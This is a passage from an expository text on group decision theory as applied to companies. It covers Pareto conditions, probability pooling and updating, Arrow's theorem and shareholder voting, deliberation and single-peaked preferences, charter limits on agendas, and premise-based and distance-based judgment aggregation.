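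Suppose Ana and Ben both think the probability of *s* could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the merger, because the merger would be worth 0.5 to Ana if the probability were 0.8 and 0.5 to Ben if it were 0.2. But if the company averages their utilities, the merger is worth −0.1 in both states, so the company prefers the status quo. The company therefore breaks the new requirement even though the partners have the same range of beliefs.

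Kurata and Nakamura prove that when utilities are independent, a group that meets the requirement can give weight to more than one member's utilities only if those members all have the same exact probabilities.

Kurata and Nakamura trace the problem to the requirement itself. Ana and Ben reserve judgment for opposite reasons, since each is thinking of the state that the other hopes to avoid. They therefore propose applying the requirement only when members agree about the value of the possible outcomes.

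This version still restricts what the group can believe. In Kurata and Nakamura's example, two politicians would each gain 30 from a reform in a good state and lose 70 in a bad one, so the reform is worthwhile only if the good state has a probability of at least 0.7. One politician puts that probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and the other between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo, but a group that settled on 0.8 would adopt it. Their condition prevents this by requiring the group to find at least one probability between 0.3 and 0.6 plausible. The group could meet it by adopting 0.5 as its only probability.

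Sometimes the group has to be undecided too. If both politicians thought that anything from 0.2 to 0.8 was plausible, the group's range would have to include both extremes. The group would then need a further rule for making decisions, such as choosing the option with the best worst case.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Another response to the merger example is that the company should reject the merger. Ana and Ben agree on it only because they disagree about what it will lead to. Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*, and he and others concluded that we should weaken the Pareto principle instead of restricting the members.

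*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, so he will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six. Each puts his own chance at 85% or more. They can't both be right, and if they had similar beliefs they would not fight. Their average utility from the duel is −2 whoever wins.

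Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the Pareto principle only to options where all members agree on the probability of each outcome. If all members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that a group satisfies this condition exactly when its utilities and probabilities are each a weighted combination of its members'. The rule that rejected the merger combines them this way. This removes the impossibility without restricting members' beliefs or values.

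A later version of the principle, from *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler 2013), covers more cases. It requires that everyone prefer an option and that some shared set of beliefs would make it attractive to all of them. The merger fails this test because it is worthwhile for Ana only if the probability of *s* is above 0.55, and for Ben only if it is below 0.45. But suppose an investment would earn each of them 1 in *s* and lose each of them 1 in *t*. Ana puts the probability of *s* at 0.8 and Ben puts it at 0.6. Any probability in that range would make the investment attractive to both, so their agreement counts even though their probabilities differ.

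The case for weakening the Pareto principle is that people can be wrong about facts in a way that they cannot be wrong about their tastes. Two people who trade apples for oranges because they like different fruit can both gain, but if they bet against each other on tomorrow's weather, at least one of them has probably misjudged the odds. Mongin argues that the principle assumes people have the final say about their own values. Nobody has that authority over factual questions, which we settle with logic and evidence.

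Mongin admits that the distinction is not clean. We think a hole in the ozone layer is bad because of certain scientific facts, and a large fortune is worth little to someone who knows he will die tomorrow. Values that rest on mistaken beliefs may deserve as little deference as the beliefs do. He still thinks the weaker principle has a better foundation than the original.

### Testing the two replies

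The group also needs more information to apply the weaker principle. Under the original principle, the company only has to know which options Ana and Ben prefer. To tell whether their agreement is spurious, it has to know their probabilities and utilities separately.

Their choices may not reveal this. Ana's view of the merger fits a probability of 0.8 with values of 0.9 and −1.1, but it also fits a probability of 0.5 with values of 1.44 and −0.44. Ben's view fits a probability of 0.5 with values of −0.44 and 1.44. Described this way, the partners have the same beliefs, the merger is worth 0.5 to the company in both states, and their agreement no longer looks spurious.

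We could test Ana's beliefs by offering her bets on *s* only if we assumed that money was worth the same to her in both states. Dietrich notes that one could respond by giving up the notion of spurious unanimity and keeping the full Pareto principle. This goes too far for a company whose partners can talk to each other. If Ana says she expects customers to keep buying machines, and Ben says he expects them to stop, they clearly disagree about the market.

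It may also be hard for a company to overrule its own members. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society should not use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel should be prevented. A government can decline to endorse a duel that two citizens want, but if Ana and Ben own the company and both vote for the merger, nobody else has the authority to stop it. The company can act on its averaged attitudes only if the partners have agreed to follow them, or have given the decision to someone who will.

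The alternative is to restrict the members so that the company never has to overrule them. Requiring them to have the same probabilities would remove differences of opinion that a group may need. A company consults several experts partly because they might disagree about the facts, and it would learn little from a second expert whose probabilities matched the first's. Common values don't have this drawback, so they are the more promising restriction for a group with a definite purpose. The weaker Pareto principle seems better suited to groups that have to serve people with different aims.

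### Combining probabilities and learning

A group that lets its members' probabilities differ needs a way to combine them. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of the probabilities for each state. *Geometric pooling* raises each member's probability for a state to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and then rescales the products to add up to 1 across states. With two equally weighted members, the group takes the square root of the product of their probabilities before rescaling.

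The methods differ when the group learns something. Suppose Ana and Ben are forecasting demand and then learn that it will not fall. Under Bayes' rule, each of them sets the probability of a fall to zero and scales up the other probabilities in proportion. The last column of the table does the same for the company's own probabilities.

| | Demand rises | Demand is steady | Demand falls | Demand rises, given that it does not fall |
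|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Ben | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Linear pool | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Geometric pool | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

If the company uses linear pooling and then updates on the news that demand will not fall, it assigns a 74% chance to demand rising. If Ana and Ben update first and the company then averages their new probabilities, it assigns 65%. Suppose the company would build a plant only if the chance were at least 70%. Based on the first figure, it could plan to build if it learned that demand would not fall. After learning this, it could decide not to build, based on the second figure. Dietrich warns that others could exploit such a group, for example by delaying information.

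The results differ because Ana gave the remaining two possibilities a total probability of 0.8, and Ben gave them only 0.2. When the company pools first, Ana's opinion about them counts four times as much as Ben's, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. When the partners update first, each partner's probabilities for those two possibilities add up to 1, so their opinions count equally.

The company could keep to its plan by giving Ana four times as much weight as Ben from then on, since she was less surprised by the news. But its beliefs would then depend on the partners' past opinions as well as their present ones. Dietrich points out that weights based only on members' current attitudes cannot solve the problem, unless one member has all the weight in forming the group's beliefs.

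Geometric pooling gives the same result whether the company rules out a fall in demand before or after combining the partners' beliefs. Ana thinks demand is four times as likely to rise as to be steady, and Ben thinks the two are equally likely. Multiplying these ratios and taking the square root gives 2 to 1, or a 67% chance of a rise once a fall is ruled out. The order doesn't matter because ruling out a fall leaves both partners' ratios unchanged.

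Dietrich proves that a group of expected-utility maximisers can itself maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' rule if it combines members' utilities linearly and their probabilities geometrically. With three or more states, and if members' values stay fixed, only rules of this kind achieve this while meeting two mild conditions: the group's preferences change smoothly as its members' do, and when all members have the same probabilities, the group is indifferent between any two options if they all are. Dietrich assumes that there is always at least one state that nobody has ruled out.

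Geometric pooling has its own drawbacks. If a member with any weight gives a state a probability of zero, so does the group. This is useful when she has discovered that the state is impossible and the others have not yet heard, but it also lets one overconfident director make the company rule out a state that is in fact possible.

The group can also disagree with its members about something they all agree on. Suppose both partners think there is a 20% chance of a recession. If there is no recession, either exports or home sales will grow. Ana thinks there is a 72% chance that exports will grow and an 8% chance that home sales will, while Ben thinks the reverse. Geometric pooling then puts the chance of a recession at about 29%. The company could accept a bet on a recession that both partners think is bad, even if they have exactly the same values. If the company had pooled only the probabilities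 of recession and no recession, the chance of a recession would have stayed at 20%. Linear pooling gives 20% either way.

Dietrich replies that agreement about an event can be spurious. In his example, people agree that leaving the European Union would harm the British economy. Some think that government advisers have predicted this harm and are right, while others think that the advisers have denied it and are wrong. If the group thought the advisers were equally likely to have predicted harm or denied it, and equally likely to be right or wrong in either case, it would put the chance of harm at only 50%. Dietrich therefore asks the group to respect agreement only when its members agree on the probability of every state.

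Even then, members may have different evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben both start out thinking that *s* and *t* are equally likely. Each then finds a separate piece of evidence that is four times as likely to turn up in *s* as in *t*, so each raises the probability of *s* to 0.8. Linear and geometric pooling both give 0.8. But someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would put the odds of *s* at 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. Mongin makes the same general point, that an observer who knows how members got their information is sometimes right to depart from a probability they all share. To make full use of what its members know, a group has to ask them for their evidence as well as their conclusions.

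## Choosing members and shaping their views: how restrictions come to hold

A company that wants its directors' views to fit together can choose people whose views already do, encourage the directors to discuss a question until they see it the same way, or limit what they vote on. Passing a resolution would not give them single-peaked preferences.

### Giving votes only to shareholders

Most companies let only their shareholders elect the board. In 1983 the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel used Arrow's theorem to defend this practice. They argued that voters must decide both a firm's aims and how to pursue them. If voters' preferences differ too much, the firm will make inconsistent choices and probably "self-destruct". It can choose consistently if voters rank the options alike, or at least have single-peaked preferences. Easterbrook and Fischel thought that shareholders'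 preferences are similar enough because they all want profit, whereas employees and creditors want other things.

In 1996, Henry Hansmann made a similar case against giving every group with a stake in a firm a share of control. He argued that the more voters' preferences differ, the greater the risk of a cycle. A firm with cyclical preferences might keep changing its policies, and whoever controlled the order of the votes would have great power over it.

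Hayden and Bodie (2009), in *Arrow's Theorem and the Exclusive Shareholder Franchise*, distinguish this argument from the simpler complaint that a mixed board would quarrel and take too long to decide. A company can deal with quarrels by changing its procedures, for example by giving the chair a casting vote. But Arrow's theorem applies to every procedure, so if mixed voting leads to cycles, no change of procedure can remove them without violating another of Arrow's conditions.

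Arrow came to his theorem by thinking about firms with several owners, as he recalls in a passage quoted in *Investor Ideology* (Bolton, Li and colleagues, 2019). He supposed that all the owners wanted to maximise profits but ranked investments differently because they had different expectations of the future. He saw immediately that majority voting might not produce an ordering of the investments.

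### When shareholders agree on value

Economists in the 1970s found conditions under which shareholders would all want the firm to maximise its market value. The main conditions are that markets are complete, meaning people can trade claims to money at any date and in any possible future, and competitive, meaning no single firm's plans affect the prices of those claims.

Suppose one plan would pay Ana and Ben 100 each now, and another would pay them 121 each in two years. Ana wants the money now, while Ben is happy to wait. If both can borrow and lend at 5% a year, the later payment is worth about 110 today. Ana can borrow that much against it, so she prefers the second plan too. But if her bank charges 15%, she can borrow only about 91 against it, and she will vote for the first plan.

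Complete markets would do the same for risk. If Ana and Ben agreed on what each plan would pay with and without a recession, they could agree on which plan was worth more even if they disagreed about how likely a recession was. Each could then trade the proceeds for the claims they thought were good value.

Real shareholders can't buy a claim that pays out if a particular merger fails, so their markets are incomplete. Peter DeMarzo found in 1993 that shareholders in incomplete markets may disagree about how to maximise value, and that under simple majority voting the firm will choose the production plan that is best for its largest shareholder (described in Meirowitz, Pi and Ringgenberg, 2023, *Voting for Socially Responsible Corporate Policies*).

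Shareholders must also care about the firm only as a source of wealth. Milton Friedman argued that they should want it to maximise value even if its activities harm others, because public policy deals with such harms better than firms do. A shareholder who thinks the government is failing to control pollution has a reason to disagree.

### Agreeing on profit but not on how to make it

Hayden and Bodie begin their reply by pointing out that shareholders differ in their interests. Some belong to a group that controls the company, some also work for it, and some want their returns sooner than others. Financial derivatives can also separate the right to vote from the gains and losses that normally come with a share.

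Even shareholders who care only about profit can produce a cycle. In Hayden and Bodie's example, three groups each own a third of the internet company Yahoo!, which can merge with Microsoft, ally with Microsoft, or ally with Google.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Microsoft merger | Microsoft alliance | Google alliance |
| Group 2 | Google alliance | Microsoft merger | Microsoft alliance |
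| Group 3 | Microsoft alliance | Google alliance | Microsoft merger |

Group 1 thinks highly of Microsoft and expects the closest partnership to earn the most. Group 2 sees more potential profit with Google. Group 3 worries that a partner will damage Yahoo!'s distinctive culture, so it considers a merger the worst choice. It also expects Google to be a more aggressive partner than Microsoft. A majority prefers the merger to the Microsoft alliance, the Microsoft alliance to the Google alliance, and the Google alliance to the merger.

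Shareholders usually vote on directors, not on strategies, so two people who both favour the merger may still disagree about who could carry it out. Easterbrook and Fischel would have to show that a shared interest in profit makes preferences over candidates single-peaked, and Hayden and Bodie argue that nobody has shown this.

### The cost of excluding other voters

Some groups happen to have preferences that fit together, so majority voting works without denying anyone a vote. Hayden and Bodie accept that giving up universal domain does very little harm in such a case. But Easterbrook and Fischel's argument would deny a vote to people with a stake in the company because of what they prefer. If that is acceptable, Hayden and Bodie ask, why not limit voting to people who support the same list of directors? That would guarantee a consistent result, which a shared interest in profit does not.

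They also suggest that adding employees could make cycles less likely. If everyone judged candidates by whether they favoured capital or labour, their preferences would probably be single-peaked along that line, even though shareholders and employees would want opposite ends.

Whether this works depends on the views of the people involved. Suppose each group of Yahoo! shareholders has 100 votes, and employees now get votes too. The employees all share Group 3's ranking because they fear losing their jobs in a merger. If they have more than 100 votes, and so more than a quarter of the new total, the Microsoft alliance beats both other options and the cycle disappears. But if Group 3 had never owned any shares, 100 employee votes would have created the cycle. Hayden and Bodie accept that such cases are easy to construct. They reply that the same is true of cycles among shareholders, and that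 anyone who wants to exclude employees has to show that including them makes cycles much more likely.

A company could also let shareholders and employees elect separate representatives, roughly as German law requires of large companies. Each election would then combine the preferences of only one group, but the representatives would still have to vote together on the board.

Even when there is a cycle, an election in which the candidate with the most votes wins will fill the seat, so the company will still have directors. A more serious worry is that similar electorates could choose very different boards in successive years. The company would then keep changing strategy, which would make it harder to treat as an agent with stable goals. Many companies reduce this risk by electing only a third of their directors each year. *The Argument from Arrow's Theorem* (2021), a later book chapter,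 concludes that cycles in board elections are already too rare and too harmless to justify giving up a basic democratic condition.

### What investors' votes reveal

To find out how investors differ, Bolton and colleagues studied votes at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. Their data cover 229 families of mutual funds and 37 public pension funds, which voted on 15,035 proposals in the 2012 fiscal year. They used a method that political scientists developed to study the US Congress. It assigns each investor an ideal point and each proposal two points, one for passing and one for failing. The method assumes that investors vote for whichever outcome is nearer to their ideal point, with some random error, and finds the positions that make the actual votes most likely.

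They illustrate the idea with three investors: CalPERS, which manages pensions for public employees in California, and the fund managers Fidelity and GAMCO. The three disagreed on 1,044 of the 6,359 proposals they all voted on. If their views lay on a line with Fidelity in the middle, the other two would never vote together against Fidelity. They did so on 175 proposals, so the line fits the other 869, or 83% of the disagreements. It would fit two-thirds of them even if each investor were equally likely to be the odd one out.

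Bolton and colleagues placed all the investors on one line. Investors at one end tended to support social and environmental proposals, while those at the other opposed proposals that might cost shareholders money. They also found a second dimension, which was how strictly investors wanted to discipline managers. With director elections included, the two-dimensional model correctly predicted 92% of votes, compared with about 84% for predicting that every investor would support every proposal.

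Including director elections changed investors' positions considerably. When Bolton and colleagues used only one dimension, the correlation between positions calculated with and without these elections was just 0.63. Investors' positions on policy are therefore a limited guide to how they vote on directors, as we would expect from Hayden and Bodie's argument.

Bubb and Catan (2020), in *The Party Structure of Mutual Funds*, used a larger sample, covering votes from 2010 to 2015. They excluded about three-quarters of the 181,951 proposals, mostly because nearly every fund had voted the same way. This left votes by 4,329 funds on 43,871 proposals at 3,966 companies. The table shows how well their model fits these votes with different numbers of dimensions. The last column compares the model's fit with that of predicting that every fund votes with the majority.

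| Dimensions | Correct predictions | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 33% |
| 2 | 89% | 47% |
| 3 | 91% | 56% |
| 5 | 93% | 68% |
| 10 | 97% | 84% |

One line removes only a third of the errors. Bubb and Catan settle on two dimensions because the third mainly tracks one manager, BlackRock. In two dimensions, the funds cluster at the corners of a triangle, and Bubb and Catan call the clusters parties:

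- The *Traditional Governance Party* usually defers to managers on operational matters but defends shareholders' basic rights. It includes the largest managers of index funds.
- The *Shareholder Reform Party* supports specific changes to how companies are run. It votes much like ISS, the leading firm that advises investors on how to vote.
- The *Shareholder Protest Party* often votes against directors and executive pay to express general displeasure. It votes much like Glass Lewis, the main competitor of ISS.

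The two studies disagree about what divides investors. Bolton and colleagues emphasise social responsibility, but Bubb and Catan reply that proposals on such issues are a tiny part of the data, making up less than 2% of proposals in Bubb and Catan's own sample. For the shareholder-voting argument, it matters more that neither study found a single line on which investors' positions explain most of their disagreements.

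Easterbrook and Fischel could reply that investors agree on most proposals, and that even two dimensions give their votes considerable structure. But some of that structure comes from investors copying the same advice. Bolton and colleagues found 51 funds in nearly the same position as ISS. Bubb and Catan found that index-fund managers who treat voting as legal compliance almost always belong to one of the two parties close to an adviser. If many funds follow one adviser, their votes fit together better, but the company gets fewer independent opinions.

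These votes are also weak evidence about cycles. Investors voted yes or no on separate proposals and did not rank competing strategies. US rules prevent shareholders from making proposals about ordinary business, so the data contain few choices like the one Yahoo! faced. Neither study included employees, so we can't tell whether a mixed electorate would be less orderly.

### When investors care about more than money

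Meirowitz and colleagues model shareholders who want the firm to pursue social goals as well as profit. An investor's utility is the product of firm value and the firm's performance on each social goal, each raised to a power that reflects how much she cares about it.

For example, suppose the only social goal is clean production, and firm value *v* and cleanliness *c* must add up to 1. If Ana's utility is *v*^0.8 × *c*^0.2, her favourite policy has *v* = 0.8, and she likes policies less as *v* moves away from 0.8 in either direction. If Ben and Carla put powers of 0.5 and 0.3 on firm value, with the rest on cleanliness, their favourites have *v* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.3. More firm value means less cleanliness, so the three are choosing a point on a line. Their preferences are single-peaked, and Ben's favourite wins because it is the middle of the three.

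With a second social goal, such as better treatment of workers, investors have to choose a point on a surface instead, and generally no policy beats every other. Meirowitz and colleagues give an example of a Condorcet cycle in which one policy maximises profit, one protects the environment and one treats workers well. One investor ranks them in that order. Another ranks the environment first, workers second and profit last, and a third ranks workers first, profit second and the environment last.

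So a company could add one social goal to profit without making its majority preferences less stable, but adding two would risk instability. Stability depends on what the shareholders want, not on the company's stated purpose. BlackRock and Vanguard have announced plans to let investors in their funds decide how to vote. Meirowitz and colleagues suggest that this could make shareholders' preferences more diverse and company policies less stable.

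### When membership changes

A company that allows only shareholders to vote excludes people who may know things that shareholders don't. The staff who maintain an old plant, for example, may know better than any fund manager how long it will last. A board that chooses its own successors can also lose information if it rejects candidates who disagree with it.

Selection also has to continue as long as the group does. A public company doesn't choose who buys its shares, so its voters can change whenever shares are sold. If Group 2 sold its Yahoo! shares to investors who thought like Group 1, the merger would win every vote, but another sale could bring back the cycle. A partnership can vet new partners, but only for the views they hold when they join. If they later change their minds, it must either risk inconsistency or expel them for their new views.

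### Agreement about what the question is

A group could hope that discussion will lead its members to suitable views, instead of choosing members who already hold them. In *Two concepts of agreement*, List (2002) distinguishes two kinds of agreement that discussion might produce. Members reach *substantive agreement* when they give the same answer, and *meta-agreement* when they agree on what the question is about, even if their answers differ. For example, two directors might agree that choosing a site for a plant means balancing cost against distance from customers, but disagree about which site does this best.

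Some political theorists have hoped that rational discussion would produce unanimity. List thinks this is often unrealistic, because people can agree about all the effects of a new industrial development and still disagree about whether its economic benefits justify its environmental costs. Cass Sunstein found that discussion among like-minded people sometimes makes them more extreme, which moves their group further from others. Moving closer to unanimity may not help much either, since William Gehrlein found that similarity between members' rankings is only weakly connected with avoiding cycles.

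Meta-agreement could make a group consistent without requiring its members to give the same answer. List describes the hypothesis that group discussion leads people to do three things:

- identify one dimension on which to think about the issue;
- agree on where each option lies along that dimension;
- choose a favourite position on it, and like options less the further they are from that position.

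If members do all three, their preferences are single-peaked. But their preferences can also happen to be single-peaked when they think about the question in quite different ways.

List regards finding a common dimension as the hardest step. Where the options lie on that dimension is often a factual question that better information can help answer. But people may have to settle a conflict of values before they can agree on the dimension itself. If some members think a new plant is mainly about jobs and others think it is mainly about the local river, talking may only make their disagreement clearer.

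He treats the last step as a matter of rationality, which he admits is a simplification. Carla, for example, agreed with Ana and Ben that our board's options ran from low to high, but she had a sensible reason for deciding that a middle level of investment would be the worst. Discussion could have caused the board's cycle if one of the others had talked her into this view.

### Evidence from deliberative polls

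List and three colleagues tested the hypothesis with *deliberative polls*. Organisers interview people privately about an issue, bring them together for a weekend of discussion, and then ask them the same questions again. List reports early results from several polls on energy in Texas and one on the future of the monarchy in Australia. Preferences moved closer to single-peakedness in every Texan poll and were at least as close as before in the Australian one.

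In 2013 List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean published a fuller study. They measured closeness to single-peakedness as the largest proportion of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along the same line. Closeness generally increased after discussion, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Substantive agreement did not generally increase, so the change did not come just from people adopting the same views.

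This is encouraging, but the measure has a high minimum when there are few options. With three options, a ranking fits a line unless it puts the middle option last. There must be at least one option that no more than a third of the participants rank last. If we put that option in the middle, at least two-thirds of the participants have single-peaked preferences, even if they have never discussed anything. List cites earlier studies that found that consistent majority preferences are likely when 75% of people, or even fewer, share a line. With three options, 75% is not far above the two-thirds minimum.

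The philosophers Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello argued in 2013 that meta-agreement is much more demanding than it looks. They spelled out everything people would have to agree on for discussion to produce single-peaked preferences in this way, and concluded that so much agreement left little room for pluralism. This objection is strongest when people disagree about which values are at stake. For example, a director who thinks closing a plant is a question of safety loses something important if she has to express her view as a position on how much money to save.

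In 2021, Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy published computer simulations of how people's rankings might change as they discuss them. Discussion tended to bring the rankings closer to a structure that avoids cycles, one that resembles single-peakedness but allows ties. But when the simulated participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create cycles, whether or not the participants reached meta-agreement. The simulations show that rational discussion does not guarantee a coherent group, though they don't measure how often real discussions create cycles.

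All this evidence concerns preferences. List noted in 2002 that nobody had tested whether discussion makes members' judgments unidimensionally aligned, or whether realistic groups ever have aligned judgments on complex issues. A group agent needs consistent beliefs as well as consistent goals, so the polls are evidence about only part of what it needs.

### Relying on luck

List argues that a group can reasonably use majority voting if profiles that produce contradictions are unlikely enough. This is his reply to the objection that a procedure is badly designed if it works only when members happen to share a dimension. He compares voting procedures to houses: British builders don't make houses strong enough to survive a major earthquake, because such earthquakes are very unlikely in Britain. A group can also reduce the risk of contradictions by holding discussions before it votes.

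The comparison with earthquakes works well for groups whose members are trying to solve a problem together. It works less well if some members would benefit from a cycle, because they can deliberately try to cause one, whereas earthquakes are not aimed at the weakest houses. For example, a director who is about to lose a vote can look for a new option that will divide her opponents.

Members who join after a discussion also haven't heard the arguments that led the others to see the question the same way. A group that relies on discussion therefore has to repeat it as its members change. If the original members instead tell newcomers how to think about the question, they may miss the newcomers' best reason for thinking about it differently.

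### A charter that limits the agenda

A charter can leave members free to think what they like while limiting what they vote on. The simplest limit is to allow only two options. If our company's charter ruled out buying rivals, the directors would have to choose between building a plant and paying out cash, and two options can't form a cycle. More options make cycles more likely. Hayden and Bodie report that in a large election with six options, almost a third of all possible profiles produce a cycle somewhere in the ranking, although they think real preferences produce far fewer.

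The legal scholar Jeffrey Gordon used a similar argument to explain why shareholders usually can't vote on business decisions. There are many more possible strategies than candidates for a seat on the board, and shareholders could vote on them much more often. Gordon thought such votes would lead to inconsistent decisions, or allow some shareholders to manipulate them for private gain. He concluded that shareholders should leave business decisions to managers.

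US rules on shareholder proposals reflect this division of labour. Bolton and colleagues explain that proposals may not concern ordinary business and that most are only requests to the board. A company that wants to exclude a proposal as ordinary business can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, for permission, so limits of this kind give power to whoever interprets them.

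### One budget at a time

A charter can also require members to vote on one issue at a time. The board was deciding how much extra to spend on factories and research. Ana wanted no extra spending, Ben wanted 4 million for factories only, and Carla wanted 4 million for research only. When the directors could propose any combination, a majority always preferred some other combination to the current proposal.

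Now suppose the charter requires separate votes on the two budgets. Ana and Carla want no extra money for factories, so they outvote Ben. Ana and Ben want no extra money for research, so they outvote Carla. The company spends nothing extra on either, and no proposal to change just one budget can win.

This decision is stable, but two of the three directors, Ben and Carla, would prefer to spend 2 million on each. The charter prevents them from proposing this because it would change both budgets at once. Ruling out such bargains gives the company a consistent policy.

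### One person makes the proposals

Companies can also limit who may make proposals. Meirowitz and colleagues consider a charter that gives this right to one person, such as the chair. The members then vote only once, between that person's proposal and the current policy, so they can't cycle from one policy to another and back.

How much power this gives the chair depends on the current policy. Suppose Carla chairs the original investment board, whose preferences were single-peaked, and the company currently invests at the low level. Ana's favourite is the low figure, Ben's the middle and Carla's the high. Carla proposes high investment, and Ben votes for it because he likes low investment least. The company adopts Carla's favourite, although Ana and Ben would both have preferred the middle figure. But if the company were already investing at the middle level, Ana and Ben would reject a move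 to the high level, and Carla could not get anything she liked better. Meirowitz and colleagues find more generally that the proposer has a lot of influence, but only within limits set by the majority.

### Dividing up connected beliefs

Using a charter to keep beliefs consistent is harder. In the earlier example, the board voted on whether demand will rise, whether a rise would cause a shortage, and whether there will be a shortage. Suppose the charter leaves the second question to the finance department, and the directors vote only on the other two. Those two questions are logically unrelated, so the directors' majority judgments can't contradict each other.

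But the company still needs answers to all three questions. If the directors decide that demand will rise and that there will be no shortage, while the finance department decides that a rise in demand would cause a shortage, the company holds the same contradictory beliefs as before. Dividing the questions between two bodies helps only if one body's questions have no important connection to the other's, or if one body has to take account of what the other has decided.

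A group could instead limit itself to questions on which its members agree. List discusses a version of this idea that the philosopher John Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same policies for different reasons. For example, a conservation group can have a clear joint policy of protecting a forest even if some members want to save it for future generations and others think that destroying it would ruin the local economy.

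The disadvantage appears when the group faces a new question. If a developer offers to pay for a school in return for part of the forest, the members' different reasons may lead them to opposite conclusions. A charter that limits the group to protecting forests sets the group's purpose, but members may still disagree about whether to accept the offer. If the charter prohibits any such deal, they avoid the disagreement but can't accept even an offer that all of them think is good.

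A charter can outlast the members who wrote it, which is an advantage over selection and discussion. But a majority that dislikes its results may try to amend it. If our board could amend its charter by a simple majority, Ben and Carla would vote to allow proposals that combine both budgets, and the company would lose its stable policy. If amendments had to be unanimous, Ana could block the change and keep a rule that gives her exactly what she wants.

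## Admitting every view and giving up another condition

If a company does not want to choose its directors for their views, and discussion fails to bring those views into line, the company can accept every profile and give up some other condition. We can use the board's original votes to see what the company would then believe. The directors voted on *p* (demand will rise), "if *p* then *q*", and *q* (the company will run short of capacity). Ana accepted all three, Ben accepted only *p*, and Carla accepted only "if *p* then *q*", so the majority accepted the first two and rejected the third.

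### Reasoning from premises

In *premise-based voting*, the group votes on some of the questions and derives its other judgments from the results. If the board treats *p* and "if *p* then *q*" as premises, majorities accept both, so the company concludes that it will run short, even though only Ana expects a shortage. This rule gives up independence, because the company's view on *q* no longer depends on what the directors think about *q*.

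The board could just as well vote on *p* and *q*. The majority accepts *p* and rejects *q*, so the company concludes that a rise in demand would not cause a shortage, as Ben thinks. If the board votes on "if *p* then *q*" and *q*, it concludes that demand will not rise, as Carla thinks. Each choice of premises gives the company all the judgments of a different director.

Legal doctrine determines which questions a court treats as premises. Other groups may have no such rule, and List and Pettit point out that the same proposition can be a premise for one person and a conclusion for another. The premises also have to settle all the remaining questions. If the board had voted that demand will not rise, for example, it would still need a separate vote on whether there will be a shortage.

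Giving up independence also allows members to gain by misreporting their views. Suppose the premises are *p* and "if *p* then *q*", and Carla cares mainly about stopping the company from expecting a shortage. If she votes exactly as Ben does, the majority rejects "if *p* then *q*", and the company agrees with her that there will be no shortage. List and Dietrich proved that a rule prevents this kind of manipulation only if it satisfies both independence and monotonicity.

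### Letting earlier decisions bind later ones

Under a *sequential priority rule*, the group considers the propositions one at a time in a fixed order. It adopts the majority's judgment on each, unless that conflicts with its earlier judgments, in which case it accepts what those judgments imply. The result is always consistent, and it is complete if there are no ties, but the rule violates independence.

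On our board, the majority loses on whichever question comes last. If *q* is last, the company expects a shortage. If "if *p* then *q*" is last, it decides that a rise in demand would not cause one, and if *p* is last, it decides that demand will not rise. A chair who wants the company to expect a shortage can get that result by putting that question last, because the two directors who would vote against it can then no longer affect the answer.

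List notes that this dependence on order can be a virtue when some propositions have a higher status than others. For example, a legislature has good reason to settle constitutional questions first and make ordinary laws fit them. Companies often lack such a reason because they take up questions in whatever order they arise.

### Staying close to the members' views

Under the simplest *distance-based rule*, the group adopts the consistent set of judgments with the smallest total distance from its members' sets. The distance between two sets is the number of propositions on which they differ. Distance-based rules don't require the group to choose premises or an order.

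For our three directors, this produces a tie. Each director's set differs from each of the others on two propositions, so Ana's, Ben's and Carla's sets all have a total distance of 4. The company needs another rule to choose between them.

Now suppose the board has seven members, three who agree with Ana, two with Ben and two with Carla. They accept *p* by five votes to two, accept "if *p* then *q*" by five to two, and reject *q* by four to three, so the majority judgments are again inconsistent. This agenda allows four consistent sets of judgments.

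| Judgments on *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and *q* | Distance from Ana's three | Distance from Ben's two | Distance from Carla's two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, Yes, Yes | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yes, No, No | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| No, Yes, No | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| No, Yes, Yes | 3 | 6 | 2 | 11 |

The company adopts Ana's judgments, overruling only the narrowest majority. But if the two directors who agree with Ben switched to agreeing with Carla, the company would adopt Carla's judgments and stop expecting a shortage. Nobody would have changed their mind about the shortage, so the rule violates independence.

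The result also depends on which propositions are on the agenda. Suppose the three-member board adds "demand will rise and the company will run short". The directors' other answers already settle this proposition, and only Ana accepts it. Her set now has a total distance of 6, while Ben's and Carla's have 5 each, so hers no longer ties with theirs. Whoever drafts the agenda could therefore influence the company's beliefs by listing closely related propositions.

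With an odd number of members, distance-based and sequential rules both adopt the majority's judgments whenever those judgments are consistent. A group can therefore encourage its members to think along the same lines and use one of these rules if the majority's judgments are still inconsistent, without excluding anyone whose views might cause a contradiction.

### Leaving questions open

Our board could also vote only on whether there will be a shortage. This *conclusion-based* rule gives up completeness, because the company believes that there will be no shortage but has no view about demand or what would happen if it rose.

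This may be enough for a group that needs an answer but not a reason. A majority can support the same conclusion for different reasons, as Ben and Carla do. But many groups have to give reasons. Pettit mentions promotions committees, trusts and public bodies that must decide on particular grounds. Even our company would have trouble if demand rose, because it would not know whether to reconsider its view about the shortage.

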